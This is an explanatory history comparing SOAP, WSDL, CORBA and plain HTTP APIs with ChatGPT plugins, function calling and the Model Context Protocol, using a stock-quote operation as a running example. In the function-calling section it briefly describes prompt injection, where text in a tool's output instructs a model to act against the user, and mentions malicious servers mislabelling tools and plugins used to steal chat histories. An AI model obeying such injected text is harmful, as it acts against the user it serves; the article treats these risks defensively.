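# Why Earlier Universal API Layers Such as SOAP and WSDL Failed, and What That Suggests for AI Tool Protocols

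## APIs, interface descriptions and registries

An application programming interface (API) is the set of operations that one program offers to other programs. For example, a program can fetch a forecast through a weather service's API or charge a card through a payment company's. APIs differ in their operation names, message formats and login rules. Since the early 1990s the software industry has tried several times to create one standard for them, so that any program could describe, find and call any other program's services. These attempts included CORBA, a 1990s standard for calls between programs in different languages, and the pairing of SOAP, a message format from 1999, with WSDL, a language for describing SOAP services. None became the universal layer that its makers promised. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024, gives language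 models a standard way to list and call outside software, and it has revived the argument over whether a universal layer can work.

In March 2025, a commenter in *MCP vs. API Explained* (2025), a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News, told MCP's supporters that they were reinventing SOAP or WSDL and asked, "did that ever go well?" In *Ask HN*, smj-edison, prompted by the buzz around MCP, asked people who remembered the 2000s a similar question. One of them rejected the premise, replying that SOAP is still widely used. Whether the comparison holds depends on what SOAP, WSDL and MCP each do, and most of that builds on a few older ideas.

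### Remote calls and their descriptions

Inside a single program, a programmer who wants a share price might write the line `price = GetLastTradePrice("DIS")`, which runs the procedure of that name and returns a number. With a remote procedure call (RPC), the line stays the same but the procedure runs on another computer. Connecting code packs the procedure's name and the value "DIS" into a message, sends it over the network and waits. Code on the other computer unpacks the message, runs the procedure and sends back the result. Box, in *A Young Person's Guide to The Simple Object Access Protocol*, traces the technique to two systems of the 1980s, Sun RPC and DCE RPC, and explains that it appealed to programmers because the calling program more or less stops until the answer arrives, so the remote call feels like a local one. Programmers seldom saw the messages themselves. Wolter (2001), a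 program manager for Microsoft's SOAP Toolkit, explained that most people who used SOAP relied on a toolkit that turned ordinary function calls into SOAP messages.

The two ends must agree on how a message represents a number or text. Microsoft's DCOM and the CORBA products of the 1990s each had their own format for this, and Box notes that minor differences made the two incompatible. SOAP's designers chose XML, which is plain text with labelled tags, and sent it over HTTP, the protocol that web browsers already used.

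Even when a caller and a service agree on a message format, the caller still needs to know which operations exist and what they expect. An interface description is a machine-readable document that lists a service's operations, their inputs and their outputs. Sample messages are a poor substitute, as an example from Wolter shows. A programmer sees a customer ID of 2837 in a business partner's messages and writes code that treats it as an integer. The ID is actually a string, a sequence of characters, so the code breaks on the first ID that contains a letter. The schema is the part of the description that formally specifies which fields a message has and what type of data each one holds. Software can use it to check a message before sending it or on receiving it.

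### Publish, find, invoke

A caller also has to know that a service exists at all. The planners of the SOAP era gave this job to a registry, a searchable directory of interface descriptions. They drew the arrangement as a triangle between the provider of a service, the registry and the requester. With a company that sells stock quotes, it works like this:

1. *Publish.* The company writes a WSDL document, which lists its operations and gives the address of its server, and places it in the registry.
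2. *Find.* A brokerage that needs share prices searches the registry and gets back a reference to the company's service.
3. *Invoke.* The brokerage's software calls the service directly. The registry takes no part in the call.

The IBM handbook *Patterns* describes the same steps but calls the last one "bind". UDDI was the registry standard meant to go with SOAP and WSDL. *On the Historic Roots of Agentic AI in Semantic Web Services* (Polleres, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) describes a UDDI entry as able to hold the provider's contact details and line of business as well as a link to the WSDL file. The public UDDI registries that IBM, Microsoft and SAP ran all seem to have closed before 2010.

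The triangle is misleading because it has no box for a person. Polleres and colleagues judge that the SOAP family of standards gave little support to software acting on its own and mostly helped human developers call and combine services. In practice, "the requester" in step 2 was usually a programmer who used a search form and then wrote code.

### 200 connectors or 30 adapters

A shared protocol can reduce the number of connectors that developers have to write. Suppose 10 client programs want to use 20 services, and every service has its own API. Each pair needs a connector, which makes up to 10 × 20 = 200 connectors (fewer if some clients need only some services). If all 30 programs and services adopt one protocol, each needs a single adapter, and the total falls to 10 + 20 = 30. In general, M clients and N services need up to M × N connectors without a shared protocol, and M + N adapters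 with one. The gap widens as clients and services are added. For example, an eleventh client needs up to 20 new connectors without the shared protocol, but only one adapter with it.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Publishes Model Context Protocol Specification for LLM App Integration* presents MCP as a solution to this "MxN" problem, with language models on one side and tools on the other. The arithmetic is correct, but it applied equally well to SOAP, so it doesn't explain why MCP should fare better. The saving also depends on everyone adopting the same layer. If two rival protocols split the clients between them and each of the 20 services supports both, the count rises to 10 + 40 = 50. A single client gains nothing, since connecting it to 20 services takes either 20 direct connectors or 21 adapters.

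A subtler limit, which matters more for the comparison with MCP, is that an adapter handles only the exchange of well-formed messages. A SOAP adapter let the brokerage's program talk to any quote service that had a WSDL file, but a programmer still had to write code for each service that determined when to ask for a price, which operation to use and what to do with the number that came back. So some of the 200 pieces of work remained under SOAP, though each was smaller than before. Polleres and colleagues write that language models automate much of this remaining work (finding a suitable service, combining several, smoothing over mismatches between them), but with less transparency and control.

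### What a language model contributes to a call

A language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a network connection or run a program itself, so the application around it, the host, does that work. The host gives the model a list of tools, which are operations with a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema. When a tool looks useful for the task, the model writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text with the tool's name and the values to pass to it. The host recognises this text, has the tool run, and adds the result to what the model reads next. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises the traffic between the host and the servers that supply the tools. Under its *Tools* specification (2026), the model selects a tool, and the client, the host's connecting software, sends the request to the server. Because calls pass through the host, it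 can refuse them, and the specification recommends that a person always be able to deny a call.

### One operation in SOAP, WSDL and MCP

The line `GetLastTradePrice("DIS")` comes from the SOAP draft itself. Box, Kakivaya and colleagues (1999), in *SOAP*, used a stock-quote server as their first example, with an operation that takes a company's ticker symbol and returns the price of the last trade. DIS is Disney's symbol. Without its namespace declarations (the long identifiers that keep one author's tag names apart from another's) and some routine headers, the request looks like this:

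```
POST /StockQuote HTTP/1.1
SOAPMethodName: Some-Namespace-URI#GetLastTradePrice

<SOAP:Envelope>
  <SOAP:Body>
    <m:GetLastTradePrice>
      <symbol>DIS</symbol>
    </m:GetLastTradePrice>
  </SOAP:Body>
</SOAP:Envelope>
```

The top line is an ordinary web request to an address on the server. The header under it names the operation, and the same name appears in the body, where the input is in its own element. If the two names differ, the server must return an error. The reply has the same structure, with the value 34.5 inside an element named `return`.

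Nothing in this message tells a newcomer that the operation exists or that `symbol` is the right label for its input. (The draft is a little careless here: its prose calls the parameter "ticker".) That was WSDL's job. Christensen, Curbera and colleagues (2001), in *Web Services Description Language (WSDL) 1.1*, took the same operation as their opening example. Stripped of wrappers and prefixes, the part that describes it is:

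```
<element name="TradePriceRequest">
  <element name="tickerSymbol" type="string"/>
</element>
<element name="TradePrice">
  <element name="price" type="float"/>
</element>

<operation name="GetLastTradePrice">
  <input message="GetLastTradePriceInput"/>
  <output message="GetLastTradePriceOutput"/>
</operation>
```

The upper half is the schema, in which a request holds one string and a reply holds one decimal number. The lower half declares the operation. In the full document, message elements also tie the operation's input and output to the schema, a binding specifies that the messages travel as SOAP over HTTP, and a service element gives the network address. The document takes some fifty lines to describe one operation with one input, and it contains two errors. The service element points to a binding named `StockQuoteBinding`, but the document defines only `StockQuoteSoapBinding`.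 The sample request in the appendix puts `GetLastTradePrice` in the message body, where the schema requires `TradePriceRequest`. A person reads past both errors, but a program that worked strictly from the document would look for a binding that isn't there and reject the sample request.

An MCP server could offer the same operation with this definition, which uses the fields in the 2026 specification:

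```
{
  "name": "GetLastTradePrice",
  "description": "Gives the price of the latest trade in a
      company's shares, in US dollars. Needs the ticker
      symbol (DIS), not the company's name (Disney).",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {"tickerSymbol": {"type": "string"}},
    "required": ["tickerSymbol"]
  },
  "outputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {"price": {"type": "number"}},
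    "required": ["price"]
  }
}
```

The notation is JSON, a lighter text format than XML, and JSON Schema does the work that XML Schema does for WSDL. Most of the parts pair off:

| Part | SOAP request (1999) | WSDL description (2001) | MCP tool definition (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | `GetLastTradePrice`, in a header and in the body | `operation name` | `name` |
| Input | `symbol`, with the value DIS | `tickerSymbol`, a string | `tickerSymbol` in `inputSchema`, a string |
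| Output | `return` in the reply, with the value 34.5 | `price`, a float | `price` in `outputSchema`, a number |
| Message format | SOAP itself | stated in the binding | absent: the protocol fixes it |
| Address | top line of the request | stated in the service element | absent: the host has already connected to the server |
| Text for a reader | none | optional `documentation` element | `description` |

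MCP tool calls also closely resemble SOAP calls. In the July 2026 version described on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, a tool call over HTTP is a POST request, as it was in SOAP. The `Mcp-Method` header marks the request as a tool call, and the `Mcp-Name` header carries the tool's name, which the body repeats along with the arguments. SOAP's `SOAPMethodName` header did the same job 27 years earlier, partly for the same reason, which was to let firewalls and other equipment between the two ends sort traffic without opening the message.

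The WSDL specification allowed a `documentation` element for prose inside every other element, but its example uses it only once, for the words "My first service". The element could be left nearly empty because no program depended on it. The definition of a web service in *Web Services Architecture Working Group*, from W3C, the web's main standards body, calls for an interface "described in a machine-processable format", and software was the main consumer. Joel Spolsky, a programmer and essayist, described the everyday use in Joel on Software (2002). He types "google" and a dot, his editor lists the operations it found in the WSDL file, and a wavy red line appears if he passes a string where the operation wants a number. The editor checked the types, but Spolsky already knew what a Google search was and why he wanted one.

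The MCP specification labels a tool's description "human-readable", but the model reads it at the moment of use to decide whether the tool suits the request. Programmer Steve Krouse, whom Willison (2025) quotes, stresses that models read the definition afresh every time, whereas a developer reads an API's documentation once and writes code against it.

In the stock quote example, the 1999 SOAP reply gives the price as 34.5 and the WSDL schema gives its type as "float", but neither gives a currency. The tool's description supplies it with the words "in US dollars", for a reader who understands them, but no schema checker can test whether they are true. Polleres and colleagues also object that such descriptions are prone to ambiguity, because ordinary language doesn't specify precisely what an operation does. Researchers in the 2000s tried to write these meanings in formal logic instead, but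 few people outside universities adopted the method, partly because of the effort of producing the descriptions.

The reader of error messages has likewise changed from a person to a model. If a caller sends "Disney" instead of "DIS", the string satisfies the schema in both WSDL and MCP, so the service can only reject it when the call arrives. Box and colleagues divided the error into a code for software to act on and a sentence for people, the `faultstring`, which software "must not" act upon. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, clients should pass such sentences to the model. In 1999, a person had to act on a reply like "unknown symbol, use the ticker, for example DIS". An MCP host can give it to the model, which can correct the argument and call again.

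## What became of CORBA, SOAP and WSDL

In the early 1990s, the existing tools for remote calls worked only with C and Unix, so programmers who wanted programs on different kinds of machine to exchange data wrote the network code by hand or did without. The Object Management Group (OMG), a consortium of software makers and their customers, designed CORBA to solve this problem. A programmer would describe an operation in a neutral language, and tools would generate the connecting code for each side.

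*The Rise and Fall of CORBA* is an insider's history by Henning, who sat on the OMG's architecture board and built CORBA software between 1995 and 2002. The first version of CORBA supported only C, and products from different vendors could not communicate with each other. In 1997 the OMG published CORBA 2.0, which added a common protocol and C++ support. Java support followed in 1998, and companies soon ran critical systems on CORBA.

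Microsoft never backed CORBA. Its own product, DCOM, did much the same job but only on Windows, and Software AG's port to Unix found few users. Buyers in the late 1990s therefore had to choose between a standard without Microsoft's support and a product largely limited to Windows. According to Henning, much of the market put off choosing or used DCOM. Levitt (2001), in *From EDI To XML And UDDI*, adds that CORBA came mostly from vendors of Unix systems and that neither CORBA nor DCOM won broad industry support.

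Meanwhile, companies were building their online shops with web browsers, HTTP and Java, which CORBA's designers had done little to accommodate. Microsoft dropped DCOM after several failed attempts to make it work at scale. When the internet bubble burst, many of the remaining CORBA vendors left the market. By 2006 Henning was calling CORBA a niche technology, though companies still used it behind their firewalls and its use in real-time and embedded systems (the software inside machines and devices) was growing.

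### Getting through the firewall

SOAP began while CORBA was still spreading. According to MacTech's *UserLand Submits SOAP 1.1 to World Wide Web Consortium*, Microsoft, the training firm DevelopMentor, and UserLand, a small software maker run by Dave Winer, started the work in April 1998. That July, Winer's *Frontier 5.1 XML-RPC Specification* (1998) announced a first result, a simple XML format for remote procedure calls. The Register's *XML* (2000) credits its design to Winer, DevelopMentor's Don Box and two people at Microsoft. SOAP grew out of the same work, but Microsoft took more than a year to release it. Levitt, drawing on Box's account, attributes the delay to internal politics between the company's component and XML groups.

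When Microsoft did publish SOAP, in September 1999, the selling point was that its calls could get through firewalls. *Simple Object Access Protocol (SOAP)*, a white paper by Chappell (1999), explains why this mattered. Each request on the internet carries a port number, which firewalls use to tell one kind of traffic from another. Web traffic uses port 80, which nearly every company leaves open. DCOM and its competitors usually picked port numbers as they needed them, so a firewall that rejected unfamiliar ports blocked their calls. A company could open a range of ports, but cautious administrators disliked doing so.

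SOAP's designers avoided the problem by putting the call inside an ordinary web request, like the one for Disney's share price. To a firewall, it looked much like a submitted web form. Administrators could still block SOAP because its messages carried their own content type. Henning agrees that port 80 was a major reason for SOAP's rise, but calls the idea of using it this way naive.

### SOAP becomes a standard

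Microsoft's name hurt SOAP at first. Andrew Layman, one of the company's XML architects, told Levitt that people were convinced SOAP "must have been a trap". Microsoft showed SOAP 1.0 to IBM and others at a private meeting in December 1999. IBM publicly backed it in March 2000 and helped to write version 1.1. In May, eleven companies, including IONA, a leading seller of CORBA software, submitted that version to W3C.

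The other parts followed within months. In the autumn of 2000, IBM and Microsoft merged three drafts for describing a service, one from IBM and two from Microsoft, into WSDL. UDDI came out that September. By the end of the year, Oracle, HP, Sun, IBM and Microsoft had promised to support the set in their products. Writing in September 2001, Levitt thought that the industry had learned from its past, and that this agreement between competitors was what CORBA and DCOM had lacked.

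W3C's process was slow by comparison. Haas's *A history of Web services* dates the W3C working group on XML protocols to September 2000. Cover Pages' archive of dated announcements, *Simple Object Access Protocol (SOAP)*, records the rest. The group published its first draft of SOAP 1.2 in July 2001, worked through more than 400 technical and editorial issues, and tracked seven implementations to check that they could work together. SOAP 1.2 became a W3C Recommendation, the equivalent of a web standard, on 24 June 2003, a little over three years after the companies submitted version 1.1. That month the programmer Rich Salz wrote that a universal messaging infrastructure would exist if the vendors kept their promises.

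W3C's staff had warned in their comment on the 2000 submission that security should be central to the design, because it is difficult or impossible to add later. The vendors did add it later, as part of WS-*, a growing family of specifications on top of SOAP. The Register's *WS-\* vs the REST\** (2006) lists their subjects as encryption, authentication, guaranteed delivery, event handling, workflow and transactions. A programmer who wants a book's price from Amazon needs almost none of these, though a bank that moves money between two systems needs most of them.

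### Amazon, Google and the turn against SOAP

Amazon offers the best evidence of what outside programmers chose, because it gave them both a SOAP interface and a plain HTTP interface when it opened its product database to its affiliates in July 2002. It called the plain HTTP interface REST. Strictly, REST is a style in which every resource has its own web address and programs work on it with HTTP's own methods, but people also use the name loosely for any plain HTTP API. Jeff Barr, Amazon's web services evangelist, told The Register that the great thing about the REST interface was that he could demonstrate it in a browser by typing in an address, pressing Enter and getting the XML back.

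Several figures exist for how usage split, and they agree closely:

- In April 2003, Lilley (2003), on a W3C mailing list, passed on the publisher Tim O'Reilly's report that 85% of the usage went through REST.
- In December 2004, RedMonk's *RESTians, Unite!* (2004) cited Barr for the statement that 80% of developers preferred REST.
- In April 2006, Barr gave The Register a split of roughly 20% SOAP and 80% REST.

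*REST vs. SOAP*, a short, undated first-hand post by Barr on Amazon's own blog, reports that the company was "still seeing" an 80/20 usage pattern. The figures aren't all comparable, because a share of developers differs from a share of usage, and Barr didn't explain how Amazon measured either. Even so, SOAP's share at Amazon doesn't seem to have collapsed between 2003 and 2006. It was already small in April 2003, less than a year after launch and before W3C had finished SOAP 1.2. Amazon's users were largely affiliates and web developers, so their habits are weak evidence of what an insurance company was doing between its own departments.

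By 2006 the complaints were public and frequent. The Register described WS-* as widely criticised for its complexity, quoted Joshua Schachter, founder of the bookmarking site del.icio.us, as saying that "SOAP is insane", and pointed out that new APIs such as Google Maps mostly didn't use it. In his article that June, Henning predicted that web services would repeat CORBA's history.

Google then withdrew its best-known SOAP service, the search API that Spolsky had used for his editor demonstration in 2002. The Register's *Google axes SOAP API* (2006) gives the limits as 1,000 searches a day with ten results each, and Google did not allow commercial use. On 5 December 2006 Google stopped accepting new users, without an announcement. The developer Paul Bausch, whose reaction spread through Slashdot's *Google Deprecates SOAP API* (2006), called the API the canonical example of how web services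 work, one that hundreds of books and online tutorials relied on.

Google's withdrawal of its SOAP search service was less complete than the headlines suggested, and less clearly about SOAP. In *Beyond the SOAP Search API*, Google engineer Lucovsky (2006) promised that existing users could continue and that Google had no plans to turn the service off. Google was moving its effort to a newer interface that displayed results inside web pages. Developers' own servers could not access those results, so the new interface could not replace the old one for some purposes. Google restored server access in April 2008 with a version that used JSON, as Willison noted at the time in *9 items tagged "soap"*. For more than a year, then, Google had changed what outsiders could do with its search results as well as the format, and a company can decide to do that under any protocol.

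Willison's collection also includes Nick Gall, a vice president at the research firm Gartner, which advised many of the large companies that bought WS-* products. In January 2007, Gall called SOAP-based web services "a hostile overlay of the Web" that had fallen far short of expectations. By November, Willison was linking to the latest round of what he called "WS-* repenting". Yet Coatta's column *Corba*, from the same year, disputed a widespread belief that web services dominated distributed computing because they were technically better. Both observations can be right, since SOAP was losing the programmers who wrote about the web while many others still took its dominance for granted. Publishers of programming books had also begun to choose sides. *Programming Amazon Web Services* (Murty, 2008) spends some 600 pages on Amazon's plain HTTP interfaces and leaves out the SOAP ones.

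### Plain HTTP, OpenAPI, GraphQL and gRPC

The replacement took longer than the arguments did. Communications of the ACM's *What Ever Happened to…and Other Tech History* puts the point at which REST and JSON had become the default about a decade after SOAP's standardisation in 2003. In that style, the stock-quote call that took a SOAP envelope in 1999 shrinks to one line, and so does the answer:

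```
GET /stocks/DIS/last-trade

{"price": 34.5}
```

The person who wrote the server made up this address. Another company might use `/quote?ticker=DIS` and return the price as a string called `last`. Nothing in HTTP or JSON settles the matter, so developers again needed an interface description. OpenAPI fills that role. Programmers at Wordnik, an online dictionary, released it in 2011 as Swagger, and it took its present name after a group of companies adopted it in 2015. For the stock quote, the core of an OpenAPI description looks like this:

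```
/stocks/{symbol}/last-trade:
  get:
    summary: Price of the latest trade
    parameters:
      - name: symbol
        in: path
        required: true
        schema: {type: string}
    responses:
      "200":
        description: The price
        content:
          application/json:
            schema:
              type: object
              properties:
                price: {type: number}
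```

An OpenAPI description of an operation that takes a string and returns a number has the same content as a WSDL one, in a lighter notation. Kin Lane, who has written about APIs for sixteen years as the API Evangelist, says in *Is SOAP dead?* that while working on a translation from WSDL to OpenAPI, he was struck by how much of the supposedly new discipline the SOAP generation had anticipated. But Microsoft and IBM had WSDL ready before most services existed, whereas OpenAPI arrived when thousands of plain HTTP APIs were already running, and it described what their developers had built.

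Two other styles came out of large companies with particular problems. Facebook released GraphQL in 2015. With it, a client sends a query that names exactly the fields it wants, which suits a phone app that would otherwise make five calls to fill one screen:

```
{ stock(symbol: "DIS") { lastTradePrice } }
```

Google released gRPC in the same year, for fast traffic between a company's own servers. It is a remote procedure call once more, with compact binary messages in place of XML:

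```
rpc GetLastTradePrice (TradePriceRequest) returns (TradePrice);
```

Put beside the WSDL operation of 2001, that line has the same three parts: a name, an input message and an output message.

None of these became the one layer for everything. Postman's *2025 State of the API Report* (2025), a survey of more than 5,700 developers and managers by a company that sells API tools, found that 93% used REST. Half used webhooks, which notify a client when something happens so that it need not keep asking. WebSockets, which keep a connection open for traffic in both directions, were used by 35%, and GraphQL by 33%. These shares total 211%, so the average respondent uses at least two styles. Each style does something well that the others do badly. A plain HTTP request cannot notify a client an hour later that a payment has cleared, and gRPC's binary messages need a bridge before ordinary web clients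 can use them. Postman has separate client programs for GraphQL, gRPC, WebSocket and MCP.

The 93% also overstates how much those APIs have in common. Any two SOAP services share a message envelope and a way of reporting errors, while two REST services may share only HTTP, with each provider choosing its own operation names, login method and error format. *Translating The First Batch Of API Operations Into Real World Capabilities* (Lane, 2026) reports that the directory APIs.io now indexes more than 1,151,000 operations in over 213,000 APIs from some 43,900 providers, or about 26 operations per provider. One of them is `POST /api/v1/pa/refunds/create`. A programmer can guess that it creates a refund, but not what `pa` stands for, whose money moves, or whether calling it twice pays the customer twice. OpenAPI can record all of that if the provider writes it down, but it doesn't make refunds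 work the same way across providers.

### Three senses of "failed"

People who say that SOAP failed may mean that it disappeared, that it lost the public web, or that it never let programs find and combine services by themselves, as its promoters had suggested it would. These are separate claims, and the evidence for them differs a good deal:

| Scheme | Did it disappear? | What happened on the public web? | Did it deliver automatic discovery and assembly? |
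|---|---|---|---|
| CORBA | No: a niche by 2006, growing in embedded systems | Never took hold | No |
| DCOM | Nearly: a few Windows specialists | Never took hold | No |
| SOAP and WSDL | No: still common inside large companies | Lost to plain HTTP | No |
| UDDI's public registries | Yes, apparently before 2010 | Closed | No |
| Plain HTTP with OpenAPI | No | Won | No |

SOAP has clearly not disappeared. In August 2026 Lane wrote that it was still running in production across most large enterprises. That is an experienced observer's judgement, not a count, but survey figures also show continued use. In Postman's *2023 State of the API Report*, 26% of respondents used SOAP, compared with 11% for gRPC. This was a fairly steep decline from 34% a year earlier, but it came some sixteen years after Gall's verdict.

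SOAP was always the minority choice at Amazon, where four in five early users passed it over, yet Amazon took until 2025 to schedule its end for S3, the file storage service it launched in 2006. AWS's *Appendix* gives 31 October 2025 as the end of life and says the interface is closed to new customers, while AWS's *Operations on the Service (SOAP API)* gives 31 August. Switching the interface off would have broken the programs that companies had written against it.

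SOAP's software has also outlasted its message format. Axis2 is a toolkit from the SOAP era, and Apache's current guide to it explains how to offer an existing service to AI assistants through MCP. MCP clients cannot call a SOAP service directly, since they expect JSON and get XML. Changing a configuration file lets the service accept JSON, and its Java code stays the same. But if a request is malformed, for instance because it lacks an outer bracket, Axis2 still returns a SOAP error in XML, which MCP clients cannot parse, according to the guide. For companies that would rather leave the old service alone, Lane recommends wrapping it, which means putting a small program in front of it to translate.

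"Lost the public web" fits SOAP and WSDL well, and the Amazon and Google episodes are the main evidence. It fits CORBA and DCOM less well because they had no public web presence to lose. Their calls mostly stayed inside company networks, partly because of Chappell's firewall problem. People who cite SOAP's fate as a warning usually mean this second sense, losing the public web, which concerns the format outside developers preferred when they had a choice. Inside a company, a manager or software supplier often chose for the developers.

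Only the third claim applies to every row of the table. In September 1999, Microsoft presented XML messages as a way for services to describe their capabilities, so that any other service, application or device on the internet could easily invoke them. Toolkits made services easier to invoke, but programmers still had to find and combine them. Neither the formal-logic descriptions of the 2000s, known as Semantic Web Services, nor plain HTTP changed that. In Postman's 2025 survey, 55% of respondents struggled with inconsistent documentation and 34% could not find existing APIs, in many cases ones their own organisation had built.

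## How language models call tools, and how MCP works

In March 2023, OpenAI began to connect ChatGPT to outside services through plugins. Each plugin relied on an OpenAPI description, a kind of document programmers were already writing for each other. The first plugins came from twelve companies, including Expedia, Slack and Wolfram. OpenAI closed plugins a year later, but by then it had released function calling, which is the basis of the tool calls that MCP now carries.

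### ChatGPT plugins and function calling

To make a plugin, a company needed an HTTP API, an OpenAPI description of it, and a manifest, which is a short file that links to the description. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* includes a twelve-line manifest for a to-do list, with one description for the user ("Manages your TODOs!") and one for the model ("An app for managing a user's TODOs"). The user chose plugins at the start of a conversation. ChatGPT then put the plugins' documentation into the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once, and the model called a plugin's API when the user's request needed it.

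A company that already had an OpenAPI description had little left to do to build a plugin. OpenAI expected open standards to emerge for this kind of interface and presented plugins as an early attempt at one. But OpenAI also ran the plugin store, so it could end the experiment on its own.

On 13 June 2023, OpenAI gave developers a similar ability for applications of their own. With function calling, as OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) describes it, the developer sends the model a JSON Schema for each available function along with the user's message. OpenAI had trained two models further, so that they could detect when a message called for a function and reply with JSON that fitted it. For "What's the weather like in Boston?" the reply would be, in outline:

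```
{"name": "get_current_weather",
 "arguments": {"location": "Boston", "unit": "fahrenheit"}}
```

Willison (2023) explained the same day that the developer's code then runs the function and returns the result to the model, which continues from there. Function calling defined how a model indicates which function it needs, but the developer still had to write that function, and anyone who wanted the same weather service in a different application had to write it again.

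OpenAI also warned that text in a tool's output could instruct the model to do things the user never intended, as a proof-of-concept exploit had shown. It advised developers to take information only from trusted tools and to have the user confirm any action with real consequences, such as sending an email or making a purchase.

### Why OpenAI closed plugins

In November 2023, OpenAI introduced GPTs, custom versions of ChatGPT that anyone could build without code. A GPT could call outside APIs through "actions". According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPTs* (2023), the design of actions drew on the plugin beta and gave developers more control over the model and how it called their APIs. Developers could reuse their plugin manifests. Just before Christmas, OpenAI emailed plugin developers and asked them to turn their plugins into GPTs. According to *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, a notice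 on OpenAI's forum, users could not start new plugin conversations after 19 March 2024 or continue existing ones after 9 April.

OpenAI said it was phasing out plugins because users and builders had taken up GPTs. According to its help centre, the plugin store had just over 1,000 plugins, while the GPT Store already had hundreds of thousands of GPTs. The comparison is lopsided, since a GPT takes one conversation to make and a plugin needed a working API. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in an earlier interview that plugins "don't have product market fit". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Pissed Off Developers by Phasing Out Plugins for GPTs* reports that OpenAI later asked the publisher to take the interview down. Gizmodo also suspected a security motive, because researchers had told Wired that attackers could use plugins to steal a person's chat history.

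None of these reasons concerns OpenAPI, and the descriptions carried over into actions. What OpenAI withdrew was a product, as Google had done with its SOAP search service. (In 2026 ChatGPT again has a "Plugin directory", with entries for Zendesk and OneNote, but OpenAI has reused the old name for a later product.)

### Host, client and server

Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, about seven months after the last plugin conversations ended. In function calling, each application's developer supplies both the definition of a function and the code that runs it. MCP moves both into a separate program, called a server, that any compatible application can connect to.

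In the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a host, such as a chat program or code editor, runs one client for each server it connects to. A host connected to servers for a laptop's files, a company database and stock quotes therefore has three clients. The server for the files can run on the laptop, and the stock-quote server can run anywhere on the internet.

This separation keeps most of a conversation away from the servers. The host holds the full history, and a server should receive only what it needs. If a user writes a long message about whether to sell some Disney shares before a divorce, the stock-quote server receives only "DIS". The protection is incomplete because the model writes the arguments of each call and can copy in anything it has read, including text from another server. The specification therefore recommends that clients show a tool's inputs to the user before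 sending them.

Messages between client and server follow JSON-RPC, a simple convention for remote procedure calls in JSON. Each request has an identifier, the name of a method and its parameters. The response repeats the identifier and contains either a result or an error.

### A tool call, step by step

A small server that Willison built in July 2026 shows the sequence. It gives a model access to databases published with Datasette, Willison's own software for exploring data, and it has three tools: `list_databases`, `get_database_schema` and `execute_sql`. Willison connected it to Claude and typed "what has Simon said recently about MCP?" In general, such a question goes through these steps:

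1. *List.* The client sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns the definitions of its tools. The list may depend on the user's permissions.
2. *Place.* The host puts the definitions into the context window, together with the question. If two servers both have a tool named `search`, the host should tell them apart, for example by adding the server's identifier to each name.
3. *Choose.* The model either answers directly or writes a tool call.
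4. *Check.* The host runs the call, refuses it or shows it to the user for approval.
5. *Call.* The client sends a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and its arguments. The server validates the arguments and does the work.
6. *Return.* The server sends back text, an image, sound or structured data. The host adds the result to the context window, and the model goes back to step 3.

Claude ran seven separate SQL queries before it answered Willison, so one question took at least seven tool calls.

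MCP defines messages only for steps 1, 5 and 6. Steps 2 to 4 take place inside the host, and the specification makes recommendations for them but doesn't require a particular design. Steps 2 and 3 include much of the work that SOAP left to programmers. How well a model does this work can vary from one model to another, even when MCP is unchanged and the connection works correctly. A test of whether models use unfamiliar tools well is therefore mostly a test of the model, the host and the tool's description.

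Different parties control different steps:

| Decision | Who makes it | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Which servers to connect | The user, or an administrator in a company | The service's login |
| Which tools the list includes | The server's operator | The user's permissions |
| Which definitions the model reads | The host | The size of the context window |
| Which tool to call, with what arguments | The model | The tool's schema |
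| Whether the call goes ahead | The host, with the user if it shows a prompt | The host maker's own rules |
| What the call does | The server | Its checks on inputs and access |

### Where a person's consent comes in

Consent usually begins when a user connects a server. For a remote service with accounts, the user signs in through a browser and approves the host's access. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes an option in which an administrator authorises a server once and employees then get access through the company's login system, without setting anything up themselves.

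Model Context Protocol (2025), the specification of that November, states that users "must explicitly consent to and understand all data access and operations", but its detailed rules for tools use "should", which in standards documents marks a strong recommendation. Under these rules, hosts should make clear which tools the model can use, show when it uses one and present confirmation prompts. One passage recommends these prompts for operations in general, and another only for "sensitive operations". A host could therefore conform to the specification whether it asked for approval of all seven of Claude's queries or none of them.

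A host also cannot easily determine which operations are sensitive. A server can attach annotations describing a tool's behaviour, but the specification requires clients to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, because a malicious operator could mark a tool that deletes files as harmless. The server, in turn, cannot tell from the standard fields of a `tools/call` request whether a person approved it. Consent in MCP therefore depends mainly on what the host's makers build in.

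Sometimes no user is present to approve anything. In *The New MCP Roadmap* (August 2026), MCP's two lead maintainers, Soria Parra and Delimarsky, acknowledged that its authorisation assumes a person at a browser, while more and more callers are agents running in data centres on behalf of someone who is absent. They have made a standard way to recognise such agents one of five priorities for the next versions.

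### From a session to a single request

MCP's maintainers name each version by its date. The version of 28 July 2026 is the fifth, after those of November 2024, March 2025, June 2025 and November 2025, and it made the largest changes so far. Its release candidate included a before-and-after example in which an application searches for "otters". Under the November 2025 version, the client first had to introduce itself in an `initialize` request, the start of a handshake. The server replied with a session identifier, and the client had to repeat it in every later request, including the search. In outline, the exchange on the Model Context Protocol blog runs as follows:

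```
request 1   initialize: client "my-app", protocol 2025-11-25
reply 1     session identifier 1868a90c-3a3f-4f5b
request 2   tools/call: search, q = "otters"
            header: session identifier 1868a90c-3a3f-4f5b
```

Under the July 2026 version, the client sends the search straight away, in a single request:

```
request 1   tools/call: search, q = "otters"
            headers: protocol 2026-07-28, method tools/call, tool search
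            _meta: protocol version, client capabilities, client "my-app"
```

Each request now carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities in its `_meta` field, whereas the handshake used to settle them once. The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) requires both, and a server must reject a request that lacks them. The version of this example on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog leaves both out of `_meta`, so a strict server would refuse it, just as a strict reader of the WSDL specification would have refused the specification's own sample request in 2001.

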